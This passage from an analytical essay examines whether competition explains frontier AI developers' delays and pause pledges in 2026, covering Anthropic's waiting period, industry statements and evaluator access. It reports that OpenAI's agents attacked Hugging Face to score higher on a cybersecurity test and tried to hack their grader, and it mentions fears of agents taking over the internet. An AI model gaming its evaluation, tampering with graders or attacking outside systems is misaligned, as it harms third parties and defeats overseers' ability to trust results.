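Competition may not fully explain why Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is shorter than the one in the proposed law, because the two cover different models. Anthropic's applies to any model that advances the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply to a model that is much more capable, which might justify a longer wait. Amodei also presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and says the company may lengthen the 14 days. A company trying such a rule for the first time might start with a short period even if it had no rivals.

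Both versions exempt safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capability. The two are hard to separate because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can advance both.

### What executives say they would do if rivals slowed down

Executives have often said they would slow down if their rivals did. In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic later went further, writing that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did so. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes this statement as a leading company's public offer to stop developing its most profitable products.

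Such an offer requires nothing of the developer until its rivals accept. Tech Trenches dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. But a sincere developer in the race models would make the same offer, so we can't tell from the statement whether Anthropic means it.

In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Senior staff at four competing companies wanted the option of a slowdown, but signing the statement did not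 commit them or their companies to one.

Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He asked all frontier developers to act as if the incident had happened to them.

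Anthropic took only one of Amodei's three steps without waiting for others, agreeing to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The other two, limits on the pace of development and an international agreement, depended on other companies and governments. Amodei said coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage.

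Evaluators take up staff time and may learn trade secrets, but they don't directly slow a company down. Anthropic's willingness to accept them is weak evidence of whether it would accept a slowdown. In October, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The November essay partly contradicts this, although the prospectus had already disclosed the delay in pretraining.

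OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators after Anthropic did. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz praises both companies but says neither has let evaluators see everything an employee can, because both companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition can therefore also weaken the checks that developers would need to trust each other's promises.

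Amodei believes rivals often copy good practices, which he calls a race to the top. When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. In most of the race models, by contrast, a careful developer gets no reward. OpenAI's commitment on evaluators is an example of a rival copying a practice, but Amodei gives no figures on how often rivals copy practices that slow them down.

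He also admits that the strategy contains a conflict, because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz replies that a company in second place can also set an example, so the extra influence doesn't justify racing to be first.

OpenAI's response to the November delay is an early test of whether a rival will slow down when one company does. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, UA.News reported. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes OpenAI as echoing Amodei's call for rules. Proposing future limits is different from delaying training, but after only a few days it is too early to tell whether OpenAI will change its training plans.

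Amodei has also become less clear about whether he wants a pause. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. That objection applies to a pause in the United States alone, not to the pause by every competitor that he had supported in January. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if all relevant parties joined.

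Competition law might also prevent willing companies from agreeing on a pause. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

### Rivals, incidents and rankings as causes

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training while their rivals were free to continue. These delays refute the strongest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, in which no developer will slow down unless all do. But the delays with known lengths lasted only two weeks to four months, and the longest was Anthropic's delay of Mythos, when the company believed it was several months ahead. All of these cases are consistent with a weaker version of the argument, in which developers delay only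 as long as their position allows.

The cases can't confirm that version either. Incidents, politics and competition all changed within the same few months, so any of them could explain a decision made then. OpenAI, for example, had a strong new product when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, but it also had a model that behaved in unauthorised ways. To find out which mattered more, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have released the same model if it had been losing customers.

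The public record probably also makes developers look more careful than they are. A company has a reason to announce every delay, because doing so earns goodwill, but no reason to announce that it dropped a test. Outsiders usually learn of a dropped test only if an employee talks to a journalist. The number of known delays therefore can't be compared with the number of known shortcuts.

None of the companies cited its place in a published ranking as a reason for these delays. OpenAI cited security breaches and unauthorised behaviour, and Anthropic cited security and alignment. Their written policies don't mention rank as a trigger either. OpenAI's clause depends on the safeguards of a rival's released model, and Anthropic's depends on which models its competitors have or will soon develop.

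A ranking could still influence such decisions indirectly. Anthropic must judge whether it has a significant lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which of its commitments applies. It could use public scores, but they cover only models that rivals have already finished. If Anthropic relied on them, it might keep delaying after a rival had secretly caught up, or end a delay because measurement error made a rival appear slightly ahead.

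The clearest link between a score and a dangerous act in these events involves AI agents, not managers. Axios describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt by OpenAI's agents to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and Amodei says they also tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI had set them the test, and they were not trying to gain a place in a public ranking.
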